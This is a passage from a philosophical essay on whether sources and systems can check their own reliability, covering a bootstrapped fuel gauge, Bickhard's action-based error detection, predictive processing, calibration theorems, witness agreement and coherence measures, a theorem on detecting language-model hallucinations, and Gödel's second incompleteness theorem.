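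Barnett thinks Raymond would be no better off asking the islander about something else he couldn't check, such as tomorrow's weather, because vouching for oneself is only a special case of giving unchecked testimony. This view agrees with the 60 percent in the gauge calculation. But if it is right, people need some justification for trusting perception and memory before they use them, and nobody has explained how they could get it from evidence.

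Crispin Wright argued that people don't need evidence to trust that their senses are generally reliable. He borrowed an image from Wittgenstein's last notebooks, in which a door can turn only if its hinges stay put, and said that inquiry likewise can go on only if people take some things for granted. Wright called this an *entitlement*, a kind of justification that people have without needing evidence. Duncan Pritchard objected that this defends the practice of trusting the senses but gives no reason to think that they are reliable. A sceptic can agree that people have to rely on their senses to get anything done and still doubt that the senses are reliable.

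### Sources already in doubt

Michael Bergmann distinguished harmful from harmless circularity by whether the person already doubts the source. A man who suspects that he is colour-blind can't remove the doubt by looking at tomatoes and grass and noting that he has got their colours right, because the doubt undermines every belief he bases on how colours look to him. If he had no such doubt, Bergmann would allow him to rely on his colour vision even to form a belief about its reliability. Baron Reed reports in *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006) that Bergmann conceded that circular beliefs can't answer people's doubts about their faculties but held that people rarely have such doubts.

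The distinction correctly describes the man who suspects his colour vision, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning. Neither she nor anyone else doubts the gauge. She has no information about it. The likelihood ratio is 1 whether or not she has doubts, so her lack of doubt can't make the notebook evidence.

Defenders of default trust start from the fact that nobody can defend the reliability of a basic faculty without relying on that faculty. Matthias Steup makes this point about memory in *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* He argues that if all such reasoning were worthless, nobody could give a good argument for the reliability of anything, even a car. A driver who says that her car has started every morning for ten years relies on perception to know that it started each morning and on memory to recall those mornings. Steup concludes that bootstrapping can be harmless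 when people do it critically.

Equal treatment of the faculties gives a crystal ball less support than it first seems to, because people can test its claims about a lost ring or next week's weather by sight and touch, and those claims can turn out false. The same is true of the fuel gauge. Default trust is most defensible for a source that people can't do without and can't test from outside, and very few sources fit that description. Even perception has parts that can test one another, such as sight and touch. The drawback is that someone following default trust would carry on as before even if a fault affected all of their faculties together.

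Richard Fumerton, who once called circular defences of perception "pathetic", acknowledges in *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) that the opposing view has some appeal, because if a way of forming beliefs is legitimate, it is hard to say why people may not use it to certify itself. The calculation suggests an answer for the gauge. Roxanne may use a legitimate gauge for many purposes, but she can't find out that it is good through a procedure that would certify any gauge, even a bad one.

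### Consequences for truth, justification and showing

Roxanne's conclusion is true on every view, since the gauge is accurate, but the views differ on whether she is justified in believing it. For a simple reliabilist, she is justified about both the fuel and the gauge, while her twin, with a faulty gauge and an identical notebook, is justified about neither. On Cohen's principle, Roxanne does not know the fuel level until she knows that the gauge is reliable. Barnett holds that without prior reason to trust the gauge, she is not even justified in her belief about the fuel. Those who forbid only self-support let her keep that belief. On Bergmann's distinction, the answer depends on whether she has doubts. Wright's entitlement and default trust are most plausible for perception and memory, so a defender of either can still require her to check the gauge against a dipstick.

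The views are closer on whether Roxanne can *show* that the gauge is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of "show". In the first, showing something requires only a good argument from justified premises, and Alston thought a circular argument could meet this standard. In the second, it requires an argument that a doubter has reason to accept, and a circular argument fails this standard on every view. A passenger who doubts the gauge has no reason to accept a notebook of readings she copied from it, but can accept a dipstick reading, because doubting the gauge does not require doubting everything else.

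## Whether failed actions and predictions reveal error from within

Roxanne's notebook could never give her evidence against her fuel gauge, but a long drive could. If the car runs out of fuel while the gauge still reads "¼", she knows something is wrong without looking into the tank. Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist at Lehigh University, based a theory of representation on such failures. He thinks the theory answers the comparison argument because a system can detect these failures without viewing itself and the world from outside.

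### What an action takes for granted

Bickhard starts with animals that have to choose what to do. A frog may be able to flick its tongue at two flies or a worm, while the shadow of a hawk makes it wiser to jump into the water. The frog therefore needs internal states that indicate which actions are possible and what each would lead to. Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, reasons roughly as follows:

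1. An indication that an action is possible presupposes something about the surroundings. Flicking the tongue to eat presupposes that there is food within reach.
2. The presupposition can be false. The small dark thing may be a pebble.
3. The indication includes an expected outcome, which is a state of the frog itself, such as the state it enters on swallowing food.
4. When the frog acts, it either enters that state or does not.
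5. If it does not, at least one presupposition was false. The frog's own processes can register the failure and use it to change what the frog does next.

The third step keeps the argument from being circular. If the expected outcome were a fact about the outside world, the frog would have to represent that fact, and Bickhard would be using representation to explain representation. A computer program can store the state a subroutine should end in and check whether the subroutine ended there, without representing anything outside the computer.

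Bickhard concludes that a state can represent something for a system only if it can be wrong *for that system*. Tree rings vary with rainfall, and a botanist can misread them, but a mismatch between rings and rainfall doesn't affect what the tree does. Bickhard uses the same requirement against the philosopher Ruth Millikan's view that what a state represents depends on its evolutionary history, objecting that a frog can't consult that history to find out that it has snapped at a pebble.

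Millikan does not need to meet this objection, because her theory is about what makes a representation false, and a representation can be false even if its owner cannot find out. Bickhard rightly answers that animals could not learn from errors they were unable to detect. But this shows only that animals that learn can detect some of their errors, not that the owner of a representation must always be able to check it.

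### Why Morse code is a bad model for the mind

In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S, but only for people who can already represent the dots, the letter and the link between them. Bickhard calls such representations *encodings* and argues that they can't be the basic kind, because they get their meaning from other representations. If every representation were an encoding, those at the lowest level would have nothing to get their meaning from.

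In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, Bickhard accepts that the comparison argument applies to encodings. Checking an encoding by its consequences doesn't help, because a person knows those consequences only through further encodings. But he denies that the argument applies to expectations about action, which can fail.

Bickhard adds in *Interactivism* that the sceptic's argument must contain a mistake, because if no system could detect its own errors, nothing could learn from them, and animals plainly do. This is a good reply to the claim that errors are undetectable. It is weaker against the comparison argument's actual conclusion, that nobody can establish that a representation is true, because detecting failures doesn't establish any truths about what succeeded. A sceptic who doubts all perception can also reject the premise that animals learn from their errors, since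 people know this only by watching animals.

### A robot that feels nothing at two metres

A delivery robot has a map that places a crate two metres ahead. It drives forward, counts the turns of its wheels and expects a signal from its bumper when the count reaches two metres. When no signal comes, the robot can register the failure without a view of the room from above, because the count, the expectation and the absence of a signal are all states of the robot.

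Several things could have gone wrong:

- Someone may have moved the crate, so the distance on the map is wrong.
- The wheels may have slipped on a wet floor, so the robot has travelled only 1.7 metres.
- The bumper's switch may be dead, and the robot may already be pressing against the crate.

Suppose the operator has a log of 1,000 such runs. The crate had moved in 30 of them, the wheels slipped in 15 and the bumper failed in 5. No two faults occurred together, and each prevented the signal. Before a run, the chance that nothing is wrong is 95 percent. If the signal doesn't arrive, that chance falls to zero, and the chances of the three faults rise to 60, 30 and 10 percent. The map is correct in 40 percent of failures, so a robot that redrew its map after every failure would often replace a true representation with a false one.

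Bickhard allows for this in *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, writing that a system's presuppositions can concern the system itself as well as its surroundings, and that its detection of false ones is fallible. But then the robot has detected only an error somewhere in the whole arrangement of crate, floor, wheels and switch, and not yet an error about the crate.

The robot can narrow down the cause with further actions. If it drives on and the bumper responds at a count of 2.3 metres, the switch isn't dead. A camera pointed at the floor could distinguish slipping wheels from a moved crate. But each test has its own presuppositions, and to choose among the tests the robot needs some representation of its parts. Theorems about self-representation show that this representation can't be complete. The percentages also came from an operator who checked in person.

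### Perception as prediction

The theory of *predictive processing* extends the idea of a failed expectation to all perception. It holds that the brain constantly predicts the signals from the senses and compares its predictions with the signals that arrive. The difference is the *prediction error*. The brain can reduce this error by revising its model of what is causing the signals, which is perception, or by changing the signals, which is action. To raise an arm, for example, the brain predicts the feeling of a raised arm, and reflexes move the arm until the feeling matches the prediction.

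Jakob Hohwy, in *The self-evidencing brain*, presents prediction error as a way around the checking problem. A brain cannot compare its estimates with the true state of the world because it does not have access to both, but it can compare its predicted input with its actual input. Hohwy claims that a brain that keeps this difference small over the long run will approximate the truth, leaving aside malfunctions and sceptical scenarios. He describes such a system as "supervised directly by the truth".

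In *The Self-Evidencing Agent* (2026), Hohwy says the evidence that human brains work this way is promising, but that "the empirical jury is still out". His argument about checking requires only that a system could work this way.

Hohwy uses an example to explain why the exception for sceptical scenarios is large. A householder sees a footprint in the snow and infers that a burglar has been there. The burglar's visit explains the footprint, which is in turn the evidence for the visit. Hohwy follows Carl Hempel in calling this *self-evidencing*, and it is ordinary good reasoning. But if a neighbour suggests that hoaxers made the footprint, the householder can't answer by appealing to the belief in a burglar, because that belief rests on the footprint. The householder needs independent evidence, such as a camera recording.

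There is no such camera for the whole of a person's sensory input, so, as Hohwy accepts, prediction error can't rule out an evil scientist who produces all of it.

### Whether a sensory signal is an external comparison

A robot that expects a signal from a switch and doesn't receive it is a borderline case. The comparison between expectation and signal counts as external, in a modest sense, if the two go wrong for different reasons. The robot bases its expectation on its map and wheel count. A slipping wheel can make the count wrong without affecting the switch, so the switch provides independent evidence about the distance, even though the robot makes the comparison internally. The same reasoning applies to a person who puts a foot down in the dark expecting a step and finds no step there.

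The brain's comparisons are less independent than this, because its model affects how much weight an error receives. Hohwy explains that a large error counts heavily against a model if the brain expects the signal to be precise, but may count for little if it expects noise. This is sensible, since a model that changed with every fluctuation in the signal would be useless. But it also means that a bad model can persist by causing the brain to discount the errors that would correct it. Similarly, a robot programmed to treat its bumper as unreliable could drive ten times through an empty space where its map shows a crate, and still keep the crate on the map.

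Michael Anderson, in *Of Bayes and Bullets*, objects to the picture of a brain shut inside a skull and guessing at what lies outside. He argues that if people have access only to events at their nerves because those are the nearest causes of perception, then by the same reasoning they have access only to the chemicals at the nearest synapse. He is right that an intermediate cause need not be a barrier. But he asserts without argument that any theory leading to scepticism must contain a mistake, so he gives a sceptic no reason to agree. His objection also doesn't help the person in the sealed room, who needs to know which signals share the thermometer's misprint.

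### False models that keep predicting well

Suppose the robot's software assumes that each turn of the wheels covers 0.5 metres, but the tyres have worn down and a turn now covers only 0.475. When the robot made its map, it drove to the crate, counted four turns and recorded a distance of two metres, although the true distance is 1.9. Whenever it drives there again, its bumper hits the crate after four turns, as predicted. The mistake stays hidden however many trips succeed, because the robot measures each trip with the same wrong figure it used to make the map.

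Predictive processing allows such models. Hohwy writes that as long as prediction error stays low in the long run, "it doesn't matter which model is doing it". In his example, a fielder can catch a ball without working out its path through the air, just by running so that the ball appears to move in a straight line. Karl Friston notes in *The Physics of ‘As If’* that the evidence for a model equals its accuracy minus its complexity. A simple model that is slightly wrong can therefore have more evidence than a complicated one that is right.

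Hohwy replies in *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* (2017) that action limits how false a successful model can be. He borrows an example from Hans Reichenbach, in which an observer lives in a cube with translucent walls. Birds outside cast shadows on one wall, and mirrors cast a second set on another wall. An observer who only watches might attribute the matching movements to coincidence. But if the observer can hold one shadow still and sees its partner keep moving, they learn that the first does not cause the second, which is some evidence that both have a common cause.

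Hohwy argues that a system that only receives signals can keep adjusting a false model to fit them, but one that acts successfully must be right about some of the causes and effects around it. This holds even for the victim of an evil demon. When the victim tries to raise an arm, the demon must supply the sensations the victim expects, so something in the demon's world must respond to the victim as an arm would. The victim is therefore right about how some things are connected, while mistaken about what those things are.

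This reply limits the sceptic's scenario, much as Kant's test of truth relied on connections under rules. But it does not rule out the kind of error that the worn tyres produce. Every distance on the map is too long by the same proportion, so the robot is right about which objects are near and which are far, and about what it will bump into next.

A different kind of action can expose the error. The robot drives across a doorway on its worn wheels and records a width of 0.62 metres. The manufacturer entered the robot's own width as 0.60 metres, so the robot predicts that it will fit through. The doorway is really 0.589 metres wide, and the robot jams. The prediction fails because only the doorway's width was measured with the worn wheels. Varied actions therefore test a model better than repeated ones, provided that they bring in information from another source.

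### Success, truth and usefulness

A successful drive to the crate, unlike Roxanne's notebook, is usually some evidence for the robot's map. But two errors can cancel out. If the map places the crate at two metres, but someone has moved it to 1.7 and the wheels slip so that the robot travels only 1.7 metres while counting two, the bumper touches the crate just as the count reaches two metres, and the map appears correct.

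For the simplest representations, Bickhard can say that success establishes truth. He holds that the frog represents opportunities for "tongue-flicking-and-eating" rather than flies. If the flick leads to the expected internal state, the opportunity was real. But on this account the frog represents very little. A pellet that felt and tasted like a fly would also produce the expected state, and the frog could not detect any mistake until it became hungry again too soon.

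Bickhard suggests that richer representations are webs of expected outcomes. To a child, for instance, a toy block is something to look at, turn, drop and chew, and these possibilities remain after the block is put in a box but not after it is burned. On this approach, the belief that the room is at 22 °C would include expectations about what other thermometers would read and what this thermometer would read in an ice bath. Some of those expectations are false, but the person discovers this only by acting on them. Melting an ice cube on the table can succeed without testing the false ones.

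Anderson's account separates success from truth more sharply. Artillery computers use Bayes' theorem to correct their aim, but he points out that we needn't attribute beliefs about the target to them. A miss shows that the settings need changing. If the brain updates in a similar way, prediction errors may improve what people do without showing that any of their beliefs were false.

False beliefs may even be useful because they are false. Wiese (2017) defines a *systematically beneficial misrepresentation* as one that is useful to its owner, and not merely by luck or as a by-product of something else. Purely as an illustration, he suggests that parents may be better parents if they believe their children are cleverer and nicer than they really are. If so, learning that rewards successful action would preserve the mistake.

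Hohwy maintains in his 2026 book that a model can be accurate and also serve its owner's needs. A defender could add that the parents' belief also leads them to predict things unrelated to parenting, such as exam results, and that those predictions will fail. They may well, but the parents can still decide that the exam was badly marked.

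## What can be proved about checking oneself

A long run of successful predictions can hide an error, as it did for the robot with worn tyres. Several theorems specify how much a representer can learn about its own reliability and what it must assume to do so.

### A forecaster certain of her own calibration

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considered a weather forecaster who gives the probability of rain for the next day every evening, knowing how all her earlier forecasts turned out. He assumed that she has a probability for every possible course of the weather, and that she derives each forecast from these probabilities and the record so far. He also assumed that she is *coherent*, which means that her probabilities obey the laws of probability theory. Nobody can then offer her a set of bets that she considers fair but that would together be certain to lose her money. Coherence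 is a weak requirement, since, as the statistician Joseph Kadane noted in a comment on the paper, someone who is sure of rain on every odd-numbered day and of dry weather on every even-numbered day is coherent.

Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster assigns probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. Take all the days for which she forecasts about 30 percent. If there are infinitely many of them, she is certain that it will rain on about 30 percent. The same goes for any other selection of days, such as Mondays or days after rain, provided that someone could make the selection before seeing the weather on the day in question. The proof runs roughly as follows:

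1. Define the surprise on a selected day as the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry) minus the forecast. After a forecast of 30 percent, the surprise is 0.7 if it rains and −0.3 if it doesn't.
2. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected surprise is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. This holds every day, whatever happened before.
3. Divide the surprise on the first selected day by 1, on the second by 2, on the third by 3 and so on, and keep a running total. The expected change in the total is always zero, so the total is a *martingale*, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game.
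4. The variance of a single surprise is at most ¼. The variance of the total therefore never exceeds ¼ × (1 + ¼ + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41.
5. A martingale with bounded variance settles down to a finite value with probability 1. A standard result called Kronecker's lemma then implies that the plain average of the surprises goes to zero, so the share of rainy days and the average forecast come together.

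The probability in the last step is the forecaster's own, because the zero in the second step came from her forecasts. The theorem therefore describes her opinion of her own calibration. The person who is sure of rain on odd-numbered days is as certain of being calibrated as the best meteorologist is.

Suppose that each evening the forecaster also names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum is as likely to exceed as to fall below. By her own probabilities, the results are like tosses of a fair coin. If 80 of the first 100 maxima are higher than the temperatures she named, an outsider will conclude that she guesses too low. She has to attribute the results to luck, although by her own probabilities the chance of so many was less than one in a billion. She may name higher temperatures from then on, if her probabilities already provided for learning from such a record. But she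 can't suspect that her new figures are too low as well.

Dawid argued that, for the same reason, she can't coherently recalibrate. Suppose it rains on only 20 percent of the days for which she says 30. She already knew her record when she arrived at her latest 30, so changing it to 20 would give one event two probabilities on the same information. Dawid thought that she should recalibrate anyway. In his view, people should treat their own probabilities as they treat a statistical program, which they use while it works and replace when its predictions conflict with reality. He admitted that he knew of no clear principle for when to do this, and no guarantee that the replacement would be better. Kadane answered that nobody could write down the probabilities the theorem requires, since they would have to anticipate every future discovery in meteorology. If so, real forecasters were never fully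 coherent, and they lose little coherence by recalibrating.

The forecaster's confidence is justified if her hypotheses include the process that produces the weather. In Dawid's example of a model, every day has the same unknown chance of rain, independently of the other days. After *r* rainy days out of *n*, a forecaster who starts with no preference among the possible chances will forecast (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose it rains on half of all days, but in spells, so that it rains on 80 percent of the days that follow a rainy one. Her forecasts settle near 50 percent and look perfectly calibrated, but on days after rain they are 30 percentage points too low. She was certain that no such gap would appear, and to find it, someone has to think of sorting the days by the previous day's weather.

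### An adversary who reads the forecast

Dawid doubted that a coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever the weather did, but he didn't rule it out. Oakes proved this impossible in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985). He made the chance of rain depend on the forecast so that the two never match. For instance, when the forecast is 90 percent, the chance is 10 percent.

Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* describes a simpler adversary, who makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below one half. If the forecasts for four days are 70, 40, 60 and 30 percent, it snows only on the second and fourth days. Forecasts of 50 percent or more are at least 50 points too high, because it never snows on those days, and lower forecasts are more than 50 points too low, because it always does. At least one of these two kinds of day comes up infinitely often, and the error on it never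 averages out. The adversary needs to know only the forecaster's rule. The argument works against any rule that turns the past into a definite forecast, whether or not the forecaster is coherent.

Real weather does not respond to forecasts, but traffic can. If an app predicts a traffic jam, drivers may take another road and prevent it. The theorem doesn't depend on such cases. It shows that every forecasting method fails on some possible sequence of days, and the forecaster can't rule out from her own probabilities alone that the actual days will follow that sequence.

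Belot also asked how common such sequences are. He used a game in which two players write an endless weather record by taking turns, each adding as many days as they like. The first player wants the forecaster to be calibrated on this record, and the second doesn't. The second player can always win by copying the adversary on each turn until the average error on one kind of day reaches 25 points. Her opponent can bring the error back down, but she raises it again on her next turn, and so on forever. Topologists call a set of sequences *meagre*, or negligibly small, when the second player can always keep the record out of it in this way. So the sequences on which a given forecaster is calibrated form a meagre set. Belot also showed that a typical sequence defeats every forecasting method that a computer could carry out.

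Belot asks whether it can be rational to be certain of success at a task when one knows that success is rare among the possibilities. But "rare" here means meagre, and a meagre set can have probability 1. The second player could just as easily push the share of rainy days up and down forever, so the records in which this share settles to any value are also meagre. Yet the share of heads in tosses of a fair coin settles to one half with probability 1. Belot's theorem therefore doesn't show that a forecaster will probably fail, but it does undercut the idea that the sequences on which she fails are too few to matter, since whether they are few depends on how one measures them.

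An adversary can defeat any forecaster who may not randomise. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra show that a forecaster who chooses each forecast partly at random can guarantee calibration in the long run, as long as the adversary has to fix the weather before the draw. If she secretly tosses a coin to decide between 49 and 51 percent, the adversary no longer knows which days to make wet. Her method requires the results of past forecasts but no understanding of the weather. Because it guarantees calibration whatever the weather, her good record is no evidence that she knows anything about the weather. Testing her knowledge would require checking how well her forecasts distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

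### Two witnesses who agree

The forecaster learns each day whether it rained, but people who cannot check the answer often rely on agreement between sources. Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that two witnesses, each right 80 percent of the time, both say it is true. If their errors are independent, both would say so with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the claim is true and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it is false. The probability that it is true is therefore 0.64/0.68, or 94 percent. If the second witness only repeats the first, the two always agree, so the probability stays at 80 percent.

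If the second witness copies the first witness half of the time and otherwise judges independently, their agreement raises the probability only to 86 percent. Independence matters more with more witnesses. If ten independent witnesses agree, the odds are about a million to one, but if nine of them only repeat the first, the odds stay at four to one.

If independent witnesses know nothing, their agreement is not evidence for what they say. Two people who each toss a coin to decide what to say, for example, will agree half of the time. *Against Coherence*, Huemer's (2006) review of a book by Erik Olsson, describes an unusual case in which sources that are worthless individually provide evidence when they agree. Suppose that each source affirms a claim half of the time whether or not the claim is true, but that the sources always give the same answer when it is true and answer independently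 when it is false. Both then affirm a true claim with probability 0.5 and a false one with probability 0.25, so if both affirm a claim, the probability that it is true rises from 50 to 67 percent. Huemer adds that this sort of assumption is no easier to justify than the assumption that the sources are independent and better than chance.

### No single score for coherence

One witness says that John was at the scene, another that he owns a gun, and a third that he paid a large sum into his bank account soon after the robbery. Their reports differ but cohere, which seems to make them more credible. The philosopher C. I. Lewis thought that memories could support one another in the same way. *Coherentism* makes such support the basis of justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, it holds that a belief is justified if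 it belongs to a coherent system, or some variation on that idea. If coherence justifies beliefs, more coherent reports should be more likely to be true, other things being equal.

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, tested this expectation with probabilities. They assumed that the sources are independent, that all are equally reliable, and that coherence depends only on how probable the various combinations of claims were before anyone reported them. Then they compared two pairs of claims:

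| | Both true | One true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Second pair | 10% | 10% | 80% |

Suppose the claims are reported by good sources, which are ten times as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false. The probability that both claims are true rises to 74 percent for the first pair and 85 percent for the second. With weaker sources, which are only twice as likely to report a true claim as a false one, the figures are 35 and 29 percent. So whichever pair is more coherent, it is less likely to be true than the other pair at one of these two levels of reliability.

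The comparison may be unfair, because the first pair was twice as likely to be true to begin with. Bovens and Hartmann accept that coherence can be a good guide for pairs with the same starting probability. But they constructed two sets of three claims, each set with a starting probability of 5 percent, for which the order again reverses. They conclude that their weakest assumption is that any two sets can be ranked by coherence.

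Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, found a gap in this argument. A measure that gave both sets the same score would never rank the less probable set higher. He proved a different result about the simplest case, in which two witnesses say exactly the same thing. Each witness is either fully reliable or merely guessing, and nobody knows which. If *h* is the starting probability of what they say and *q* is the probability that a given witness is reliable, the probability after they agree is

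(*h* + *q*(1 − *h*))² / (*h* + *q*²(1 − *h*)).

Imagine that both witnesses name the same culprit from a list of equally likely suspects. The formula gives these probabilities that they are right:

| Chance that each witness is reliable | 2 suspects | 11 suspects | 1,000 suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 33% | 93% |
| 50% | 90% | 94% | 99.9% |

Two guessers will hardly ever pick the same name out of 1,000, so two witnesses who do are probably reliable. With 11 suspects, chance matches are common enough that agreement doesn't settle whether doubtful witnesses are reliable. The comparison between 2 and 11 suspects therefore reverses between the two rows. A measure of coherence that ranks agreement about 11 suspects above agreement about 2 is wrong in the first row, and one that ranks it below is wrong in the second. Olsson proved that the same reversal happens for any two different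 starting probabilities below one half, so a measure has to give all such cases the same score. It also has to give that score to agreement on a story that starts out likelier. A higher score would be wrong because a sufficiently unlikely story becomes more probable than the likelier one once both witnesses tell it, and a lower score would be wrong because, if the witnesses are poor enough, some unlikely stories remain less probable even then. A measure can therefore avoid these errors only by giving every case of full agreement between two witnesses the same score, but that score doesn't indicate how probable the agreed story is.

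Huemer disputes some of Olsson's assumptions. If the starting probability of each claim is held fixed, Tomoji Shogenji's measure of coherence rises with the probability of truth. Olsson doesn't allow the starting probabilities to be held fixed, because they help determine the coherence he is measuring. Huemer also doubts that coherence depends only on what the reports say. Three separate witnesses telling an unlikely story seem to make it more coherent, whereas one witness telling it three times does not.

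Both theorems show that to judge how strongly agreement supports a claim, one needs to know how reliable the sources are as well as what they report. Agreement can still be evidence, since both theorems use the reasoning that gave the 94 percent figure for the two witnesses.

### Three judges and no answer key

Reliability itself can sometimes be worked out from agreement. Suppose that two judges answer a long list of yes-or-no questions, that they are right with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of questions on which they agree is

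*a*₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

Let *r* be twice a judge's accuracy minus 1, so that a perfect judge has *r* = 1, a coin-tosser has *r* = 0 and a judge who is always wrong has *r* = −1. Multiplying out gives

2*a*₁₂ − 1 = *r*₁*r*₂.

With two judges, the agreement rate gives one equation with two unknowns, the judges' accuracies. Agreement on 74 percent of questions fits judges who are right 90 and 80 percent of the time, but it also fits one judge who is always right and another who is right 74 percent of the time.

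A third judge supplies two more equations and only one more unknown. If the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the values of *r* are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The first and second judges agree on 74 percent of questions, the first and third on 66 percent, and the second and third on 62 percent. Someone who knows only these agreement rates can double each and subtract 1, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then

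*r*₁² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64,

so *r*₁ is 0.8 and the first judge's accuracy is 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives the other two. Nobody has looked up a single answer.

The square root could also be −0.8, which gives accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A panel with these accuracies would produce exactly the same agreement. Distinguishing the two panels takes a little outside information, however many questions the judges answer. If someone checks one question and finds that all three judges answered it correctly, that result favours the better panel by 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 to 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 84 to 1.

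Shared error does more damage. Suppose all three judges rely on the same faulty textbook for a fifth of the questions and give the same wrong answer, but do as well as before on the rest. Their agreement rates rise to about 79, 73 and 70 percent, and the formula then gives the last row below.

| | First judge | Second judge | Third judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the textbook | 90% | 80% | 70% |
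| True accuracy with the textbook | 72% | 64% | 56% |
| Accuracy worked out from agreement | 91% | 85% | 78% |

The method makes the judges look better even though they now make more mistakes. The agreement rates would have been the same if the textbook had been right on those questions. Questions that mislead everyone for the same reason can have this effect without a textbook.

A fourth judge makes it possible to partly test whether errors are independent. If they are, the value of 2*a* − 1 for the first and second judges times the value for the third and fourth must equal the value for the first and third times the value for the second and fourth, because both products are *r*₁*r*₂*r*₃*r*₄. If the products differ by more than chance allows, the errors are not independent. But four equally accurate judges who share a textbook would pass this test, because all their agreement rates would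 be equal.

### Learning what is false from what is true

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines what a detector needs in order to tell whether a language model *hallucinates*, meaning that it makes false statements. The detector has a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. It receives the true statements of the actual world one at a time, possibly with repeats, and it can check which statements the model makes. At each step, it guesses whether any of the model's statements are false. It succeeds if, from some point onwards, all its guesses are right.

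They proved that the detector can succeed for a given list of worlds if and only if the actual world can be identified from true statements alone. Someone who can identify the world can compare the model's statements with it. Conversely, someone with a working detector can rule out any world that lacks a statement already seen to be true, and can use the detector to rule out worlds that have too many true statements. Computer scientists have known since the 1960s that identifying a world from true statements alone is impossible for most lists.

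To see why, suppose that a clock will either stop after some number of ticks or go on forever, and that the model claims of every number that the clock will tick that many times. The detector first reads that the clock ticks once, then that it ticks twice, and so on. If this went on forever, all the model's claims would be true, so at some point the detector has to guess that there are no hallucinations. Say that it does so after the 40th statement. From then on it sees only those 40 statements, repeated, just as it would if the clock had stopped at 40, so eventually it has to guess that the model hallucinates. Then the statement about the 41st tick arrives, and the process starts again. The clock in fact never stops, but the detector keeps switching between the two guesses.

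The paper illustrates the impossibility with a different list, in which the true statements of each world are the multiples of some number. This example is mistaken, because the smallest number in each set identifies the world and must eventually appear, so a detector can succeed.

Detecting hallucinations becomes possible if someone also shows the detector false statements labeled as false. If the clock stops after 40 ticks, "it ticks 41 times" will eventually appear with the label "false". The detector then checks whether the model outputs this statement, and if so, it has found a hallucination. Until it finds one, it guesses that there are none. Karbasi and colleagues proved that this simple method works for every countable list of worlds.

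Both halves of the result concern what happens eventually. Nothing indicates when the detector has seen enough labelled examples, and the theorem doesn't specify how many it needs. The negative half rules out a method that is right for every model and every world on the list, but a detector could still be right most of the time about the models people use. So the theorem doesn't quite establish the paper's practical conclusion that expert labels are essential. It does show that collecting more true statements, however many, can't always make up for having no examples labelled false.

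### A model of oneself

A robot looking for the cause of a failed prediction needs some representation of its own wheels and switches. In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) argue from physics that no such representation can be complete. They treat any system as separate from its surroundings but connected to them by a boundary that carries a limited number of bits. The system reads these bits with a measuring process, which serves as a standard, as a ruler does for length. A process that reads ten bits generally needs more than ten two-state parts to interpret them, so its readings can't contain a full description of the process.

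Adding a second component to monitor the first doesn't help, because the first component is also beyond a boundary for the monitor, and the monitor needs its own measuring processes, which it can't fully describe. Fields and colleagues relate this to Edward Moore's theorem that no finite series of tests can establish what a sealed box computes. For example, a box that has doubled its first million inputs may do something else with the next one.

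They conclude that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory", in people as well as in machines, and that systems can't test their models of themselves by observation. The theorem doesn't support all of this, because an incomplete description can be accurate about what it covers, as a street map is accurate without showing every tree. The robot can't verify everything about itself, but it can measure how far its wheels carry it per turn by driving between two marks a known distance apart. They accept that systems can learn about themselves "under environmental supervision", which the marks on the floor provide.

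### Gödel's second theorem

Fields and colleagues compare one of their results to Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Gödel's second theorem, also from 1931, is more directly about self-checking. It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel proved that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and a computer could check its proofs.

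The argument starts with an arithmetical sentence, usually called G, that is true if and only if the system has no proof of G. Gödel had shown in the first theorem that a consistent system doesn't prove G. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside the system, so the system proves "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which a consistent system can't do.

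In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove every statement it can express, including the statement that it is consistent. Even if consistent systems could prove their own consistency, such a proof would be no reason to trust them, because an inconsistent system could produce one too.

A system can also be wrong about itself in the other direction, by proving that it is inconsistent when it is consistent. If ordinary arithmetic is consistent, it remains so when we add the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. Otherwise arithmetic could refute that axiom and so prove its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out. Yet the enlarged system proves its own inconsistency, so it is consistent but not true, like Schlick's fairy tale.

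The theorem doesn't rule out good reasons to believe that arithmetic is consistent. Gerhard Gentzen proved its consistency in 1936 using a principle that can't be proved in arithmetic, and its consistency can also be proved in set theory. But someone who doubts arithmetic may also doubt that principle or set theory, and then the same question arises about those. Inconsistency is easier to establish, because a single contradiction is enough. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege with a contradiction he had derived from Frege's axioms for arithmetic. Frege could check the derivation by his own rules, and he accepted it.

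## Experiments on vividness, insight and confidence in people

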